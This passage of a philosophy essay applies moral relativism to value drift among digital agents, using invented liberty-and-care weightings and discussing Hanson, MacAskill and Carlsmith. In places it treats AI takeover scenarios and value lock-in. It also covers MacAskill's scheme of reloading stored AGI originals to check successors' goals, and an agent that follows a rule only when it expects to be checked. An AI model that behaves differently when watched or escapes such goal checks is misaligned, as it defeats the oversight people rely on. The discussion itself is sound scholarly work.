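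Beebe and Sackris found that younger participants were more relativistic than older ones, which might reflect their age or a change between generations. If the difference is generational, our descendants in 2300 could answer all these questions quite differently. A theory whose truth depended on ordinary opinion might then be true for Nora and false for Tomas, and someone would have to decide whose opinion counted.

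## Drift among digital agents

Digital agents are artificial systems that pursue goals and that others can copy, modify or replace. Unlike the descendants in the examples so far, they may therefore not have parents, childhoods or limited lifespans. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson nevertheless calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and says that anyone whose instincts tell them to fight their descendants for being strange is making a huge evolutionary mistake.

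A relativist can accept the description without accepting the argument. Natural selection holds no moral standard, so it is neither an appraiser nor an agent. If Nora owes loyalty to whoever succeeds her, it is because her own standard requires it, and that requirement may have exceptions.

### What copying, speed and design change

Children pick up values imperfectly from parents, teachers and friends, while engineers can copy a program exactly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that values have kept changing partly because people die, can't precisely determine the next generation's values, and can't set up institutions that reliably pursue their goals after they are gone. He thinks advanced AI could remove all three limits. Designers could choose their agents' preferences, well-maintained agents could last indefinitely, and some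 agents could rewrite their own preferences.

Digital agents may also replace one another quickly. Forty human generations take a thousand years, at 25 years each. If developers replaced each generation of agents after a month, forty generations would take three years and four months, and Nora could talk to the last of them. She would still be alive to take back a claim she had come to reject, so MacFarlane's Retraction Rule could apply to her.

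Commenting on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson (2012) argued that when change speeds up and lifespans don't shrink, values change more within each lifetime, and older people are more likely to dislike the values of the younger and more powerful generations around them. He expects this even without AI. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the rate of technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On these assumptions, our descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps soon enough to come into conflict with us.

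Hopster thinks a future change in values is a realistic possibility only if there is positive support for it, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Copying and selection are well-understood mechanisms, but a society of copies has no historical precedent. Hanson and MacAskill base their arguments on such mechanisms, not on measurements of how digital agents' values have changed.

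Hopster also cites the philosopher John Danaher's list of the parts of a moral outlook that can change: what counts as good, who counts as a moral agent or deserves moral concern, how values rank, and how goods should be distributed. The weights on liberty and care represent only how values rank. Copying agents raises the question of who counts, since Nora would have to decide whether a thousand identical agents matter a thousand times as much as one.

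### Whether fear of AI successors is prejudice

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI mostly fear the future. They worry about a single AI that suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds three main differences between this scenario and an ordinary future in which human values drift. The AI descendants are made of "metal and math" instead of flesh, the change happens faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole world to respect the property of older minds. He doubts that the material matters and finds the speed implausible. One reader replied that he had not highlighted an obvious difference, which is that all humans die in the AI scenario. This seems right, and it has little to do with drift, because killing everyone is wrong by Nora's standard whatever the killers value.

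In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation that fear of AIs is prejudice. According to the accusation, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit violence or create a worthless future. Neither belief is true, the accusation continues, so the extra fear is only partiality towards one's own group. Hanson defends the claim that these beliefs are false by saying that AIs will resemble us, because developers will design them for human roles and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI that fits into the human economy need not have human values, and laws that protect humans may not hold if AIs have most of the hard power.

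Hanson's other defense is that future humans will be stranger than people expect. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument, but argues that if human values would drift until the resulting world was worthless by our standards, people who care about the future seem to have a reason to exert more control over it rather than to relax about AIs.

Hanson reminds his critics that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle could come to see that slavery is wrong, and then he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson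 denies that reason has done much to change values. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and Carlsmith asks why they should then have welcomed the change.

An appraiser relativist who judged by reflective standards would use Carlsmith's test. Agent relativism doesn't support Hanson's tolerance, although it sounds closer to it than appraiser relativism does. On either view, people deciding now whether to shape their successors must use their own standard. Carlsmith still feels some discomfort about controlling future people's values, and thinks Hanson is right to notice that discomfort.

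### Forty small steps

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a community of digital agents starts with the present community's weights and way of life. Each generation gives liberty a weight 0.01 lower than the previous generation did, and lives with 0.1 less liberty and 0.1 more care. After forty generations, the community has the weights and way of life of Descendants D.

| Generation | Weight on liberty | Liberty, care | Score by the founders' weights | Score by its own weights | The next generation's life, by its own weights |
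|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (founders) | 0.7 | 8, 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | worse by 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 7, 5 | 6.4 | 6.2 | worse by 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | the same |
| 30 | 0.4 | 5, 7 | 5.6 | 6.2 | better by 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 4, 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 | |

By the founders' weights, each step loses 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, so forty steps lose 1.6. But each generation, judging by its own weights, sees a difference of at most 0.04 between its life and the next generation's. Generations up to generation 19 see a slight loss, and those after generation 20 see a slight gain. The forty judgments add up to a loss of only 0.04. That sum is meaningless because it mixes forty standards, but a historian who read only each generation's opinion of its successor could easily conclude that not much had happened.

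On appraiser relativism, a founder can truly say that generation 40 lives worse, and a member of generation 40 can truly say that it lives better. Each can correctly claim the full difference of 1.6. The small steps don't weaken either claim, because a loss by the founders' weights is still a loss even if nobody notices it at the time.

Agent relativists compare each generation's life with the best life it could have had by its own weights. Suppose every generation could have lived like the founders, like generation 40, or anywhere between on the path. Generations 10 and 30 each score their own lives at 6.2, but generation 10 would have scored 6.4 by living like the founders, and generation 30 by living like generation 40. Only the founders, generation 20 and generation 40 do as well as they could. Agent relativists can therefore fault the other 38 generations, but only for living less well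 than they could by their own values, not for having those values. If designers or competitors settled how each generation lived, this criticism would no longer apply.

The test invented for Wong's theory requires a weight of at least 0.2 on both liberty and care, and every generation's morality in the example passes it. If the drift continued at the same rate, generation 50 would just pass and generation 51 would fail. The change between those two generations is no larger than any other, and Wong's actual limits are too vague to pick out such a point. But his theory implies that a drift with no natural stopping place can eventually produce an inadequate morality.

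Digital agents allow a safeguard that human families lack. MacAskill imagines a government that builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, to enforce a constitution. The government stores copies of the original system in several places and occasionally reloads one to check that the system's successors haven't changed their goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

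Whether such a check works depends on what it compares. Suppose reviewers reject any generation whose life scores more than 0.05 below its predecessor's by the predecessor's weights. All forty generations pass. If the reviewers instead reload the founders and allow a loss of at most 0.05 by the founders' weights, generation 2 fails because it scores 0.08 below the founders.

The second check also preserves the founders' mistakes. If the founders would have lowered their weight on liberty to 0.4 after learning what neglect does to people, the reviewers would be blocking a change the founders would have endorsed. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and newer ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress might similarly need new minds whose training doesn't fix their moral views too firmly.

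### When small differences become large ones

The way of life in the table changes as slowly as the weights do, but powerful agents might change it faster. In a later essay in the same series as his reply to Hanson, Carlsmith examines the idea that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to terrible results. Two sets of values may favor the same choices in familiar cases but very different ones when an agent can search every possibility. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

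In every row of the running example's table, liberty and care add up to 12. Suppose generations 19 and 21 can choose any combination with that total, up to 10 points of either. Generation 19 has a weight of 0.51 on liberty, so it chooses 10 points of liberty and 2 of care. Generation 21 has a weight of 0.49, so it chooses 2 of liberty and 10 of care. The change from the first choice to the second lowers the score from 7.6 to 4.4 by the founders' weights, but only from 6.08 to 5.92 by generation 19's. Generations close together barely disagree about the change, while the founders consider it a large loss.

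Carlsmith asks why this worry should stop at AIs. Some of his friends would be content to repeat one ideal experience forever, or to live in a machine that simulates a good life. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments he is discussing, thinks either choice would leave the future without value. If small differences in values matter so much, people are dangerous to each other and even to themselves, since reading a book or having indigestion might change one's values for no good reason. By this reasoning, a person could safely give power only to their present self. Carlsmith explores this view without accepting it, and thinks many humans would create a much better future than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

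Readers disputed how far the worry extends. In the discussion headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one argued that if adding powerful agents with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, and it doesn't seem to be. More people bring more trade and invention, so each person may control more even as their share of the total shrinks. Another replied that in ordinary life people care about one another and want many of the same things, whereas Carlsmith was asking about a single agent remaking the universe. For Nora, the answer depends on her successors' weights, how much power they have, and how it is divided. A thousand agents that give liberty a weight of 0.49 and have to bargain with their neighbors may leave her better off than a single agent with the same weight that doesn't have to bargain.

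### Selection for whatever spreads

A population's values can drift without any agent changing its values. Suppose 99% of a population of digital agents share the values of Descendants D, and 1% share those of E. The D agents spend some of their resources looking after one another, so their numbers grow by 5% a week. The E agents spend everything on making more producers, so their numbers grow by 10% a week. After 99 weeks, the E agents outnumber the D agents.

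According to a summary of a talk by Carlsmith, this could happen even if engineers solve the technical problem of giving AIs the goals they intend. Values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" values that favor growth and power for their own sake. The summary doesn't include an estimate of the disadvantage, which could be small. D agents who wanted to survive might grow quickly now and look after one another later. The talk focuses most on failures of the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. In the example, D can copy E's strategy only by temporarily giving up the care that distinguishes D from E.

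Agent relativists may find nobody to blame, since each agent follows its own standard and no one decided that E should inherit the world. But if D's standard requires them to protect their way of life, agent relativists can say that D ought to restrict copying while they are still the majority. Nora, who gives E's way of life a score of 1, will think the outcome terrible, as would D, and only the appraisers whom the process has multiplied approve of it.

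In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or competition might make the fittest values the most common. He denies that agents have stable values because they are immortal or easy to copy. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software decays. He thinks such a takeover would require something like one AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

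MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers this, since reloading a stored original is a specific method for keeping goals stable. But the method assumes that engineers can reliably give an AGI the constitution as its goal, and that someone has enough power to enforce it. MacAskill thinks a single power is reasonably likely to dominate within decades of AGI's arrival. He adds that rulers could start with a modest advantage, stay in office for ten years, and use that time to secure the next twenty.

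The two also disagree about what to do. MacAskill's book recommends enough central power to preserve many different values and to give people time to reflect. Hanson thinks a body strong enough to limit competition between values is the most likely thing to freeze them. MacAskill partly concedes this with his term "lock-in paradox," which means that we must make some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. If D limit copying to stop E, whoever enforces the limit will also influence which other values can grow.

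More reflection may not help either. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that if there are no objective moral truths, we have little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same conclusions. So two copies of Nora who start with the same weight of 0.7 but reflect on different evidence might each end up with a reflective standard by which she would condemn the other's.

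### Whether a digital agent accepts a standard

Agent relativists judge agents by the agents' own standards, so their view applies to digital agents only if those agents have standards. On Harman's account, having standards requires intending to act on some demand. A filter that deletes insults from messages has no intentions, so it doesn't accept a demand to be polite. A better candidate is an agent that includes a rule in its plans, gives up advantages to follow it, and corrects itself after breaking it. If it follows the rule only when it expects someone to check, it accepts at most a demand to avoid being caught.

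An agent may accept some demands but not the ones that matter to us. If it has no concern for human beings, it is in the position of Harman's Martians. On Harman's view, Nora can still blame the company that released it, because the company's staff presumably accept a demand not to endanger people.

Under a group version of agent relativism, it is hard to say which agents form the group. The candidates include all running copies of one program, all versions in a lineage, and the people and agents who work together. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued against treating even copies of the same model as one AI. The reader compared AIs to clever people, who could in principle combine against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. The reader expected that AIs wouldn't combine either.

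Copies can have identical values and still want incompatible things. Carlsmith points out that egoists are badly aligned with each other, because Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Two copies of Bob would have the same problem, since each wants things for himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. That depends on what Stalin valued, because his copies would cooperate if he wanted communism, but would have a reason to plot against each other if he wanted to be in charge. So identical origins don't guarantee shared norms. Harman's test is whether the copies have an implicit agreement.

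Copying can also change a group's norms without changing any member's values. Suppose 60 agents give liberty 0.7 and 40 give it 0.3. The average is 0.54, and by that weight the present community lives better than D, by 6.16 to 5.84. Copying each of the 40 once lowers the average to about 0.47, and D then live better, by about 6.11 to 5.89. If the average determines what is right for the group, anyone who can run 40 more copies can change what is right for it. A majority rule has the same problem, since the second set of values now has 80 supporters against 60. Harman's version avoids it because it depends on what each agent accepts.

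Human schools already raise the question of whether accepting a value counts if someone else instilled it. Digital agents add a distinction between creating an agent and altering one. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert it toward a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. But he adds in a footnote that AI training today differs from creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. If a system already accepts some demands and training replaces them, agent relativists have to decide whether to judge its later acts by the old demands or the new ones. Harman's theory points to the new ones, since the agent now reasons from those. The old demands may matter for judging the trainers, if the trainers'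 own standard forbids overriding other agents' values.

Some agents may alter their own beliefs or preferences. MacAskill describes a zealot who makes himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind, and a partisan who gives herself an unalterable preference for her party. Under Harman's theory, the zealot may still have a duty to tolerate heretics if he rejects that duty only because of his certainty, which is irrational. The partisan has no false belief and makes no error in reasoning, so if she did wrong at all, it was when she made the change, by the standard she held then.

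### Whether digital agents are appraisers

If digital agents make moral judgements, appraiser relativists must say that those judgements are true by the agents' own standards, just as Nora's are by hers. According to Dreier's internalism, making a moral judgement requires having a motivating reason, so a program that prints "cruelty is wrong" but has no tendency to avoid cruelty is only reporting what people say. This condition doesn't require biology or, as far as the argument goes, consciousness.

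Harman compares moral judgements to judgements about motion. People who have never thought about relativity still judge motion correctly relative to some background, because they respond to movement against that background whether they realize it or not. Harman thinks it makes sense to call their judgements true on that basis, and says the same about people who believe in absolute moral truths. By extension, a digital agent's moral judgements could be true or false relative to the framework they follow, even if the agent described that framework wrongly. If its verdicts changed with the wording of the question and followed no framework, they could not be true or false in this way.

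Adding appraisers doesn't change what is true for Nora. If a million copies of Tomas say that D live better than the present community, they all speak truly by the standard they share, and Nora still speaks truly by hers when she denies it. Copying can affect only claims about "our" standards, since whoever counts as "us" may soon be outnumbered.

Counting digital agents as appraisers can also mean that their values are not just a defect. An engineer who finds that a program weighs liberty at 0.3 when she intended 0.7 will call this an error, and by her specification it is. But if the program is an appraiser, its judgement that 0.3 is better may be true by its own standard, as Tomas's is. The engineer can still correct the program if her standard permits, but she can't claim that she is obliged to because it is mistaken about what is good.

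### Wong's limits without childhood or kinship

Applying Wong's five limits to digital agents extends his theory. Morality would have the same functions, but the facts about the agents would differ.

The need for reciprocity is a limit because most people are partly self-interested. Copies that all want the same result, and have no interest in their own survival, don't need reciprocity. If one of them shuts down to free memory for the others, it loses nothing it values. Copies of an egoist would need reciprocity as much as people do, and so would separate lines of agents with different goals. The limit therefore depends on the agents' motives, which designers can choose.

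Effective agency, the ability to set priorities and act on them, seems necessary for any agent. Self-esteem, which Wong includes in effective agency, may be something only humans need. It is also unclear whether each copy of a digital agent needs the ability or only the system it belongs to. A copy that exists for ten minutes to check a column of figures can leave planning to the system, but a person who left all planning to an employer would lack something Wong thinks people need.

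The requirement that morality leave room for personal ties applies least well to digital agents, because agents that are capable from the start don't need parents. If everyone were like this, Wong's argument would give no one a reason to favor anyone. The argument still applies to any humans who live with digital agents, so a shared morality would have to let human parents put their own children first, even if the digital members found this inefficient.

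The requirement that a regime be justifiable to the people it governs forbids subordinating them on false grounds, but it may no longer constrain rulers who can design their subjects. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship after the arrival of AGI would probably endorse the regime, because its members would have been designed to. The rulers would not need a myth about natural inferiority, since they could tell their subjects truthfully who designed them and why, and the subjects would approve. The requirement would still protect agents that can assess reasons and refuse.

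Exact copies of an agent don't disagree at first, so they have no use for accommodation, the willingness to live constructively with people who disagree. But they may come to disagree as they learn from different experiences, and then they need it for the same reason people do. A system could instead remove the disagreement by reloading the original whenever a successor deviates. It is hard to say whether this violates the limit that accommodation sets. After the correction, there is nobody left to accommodate, but the correction itself looks like the persecution that accommodation rules out.

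The verdict on Descendants E also changes if they are digital. If they are human, Wong can say that a morality concerned only with output neglects what people need to cooperate and flourish. But if they are digital copies that want only output and never deal with anyone else, they may cooperate perfectly and have no conflicting motives to put in order. Wong could then call their morality adequate for beings like them, or say that they have no morality because they have no problem for morality to solve. Nora would still prefer that they not replace us, but either way she would lose the support that Wong's theory gave her against the human E.

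She regains it if the digital E share a world with human beings. Their norms must then secure largely voluntary cooperation between the two groups, and a morality that counted people only as inputs to production would not meet the human members' needs, however well it suited everyone else. How much this protects people depends on whether E need their cooperation. If E can produce more without human help, Wong's account of what morality is for gives them no reason to include human beings in the group whose cooperation morality serves.
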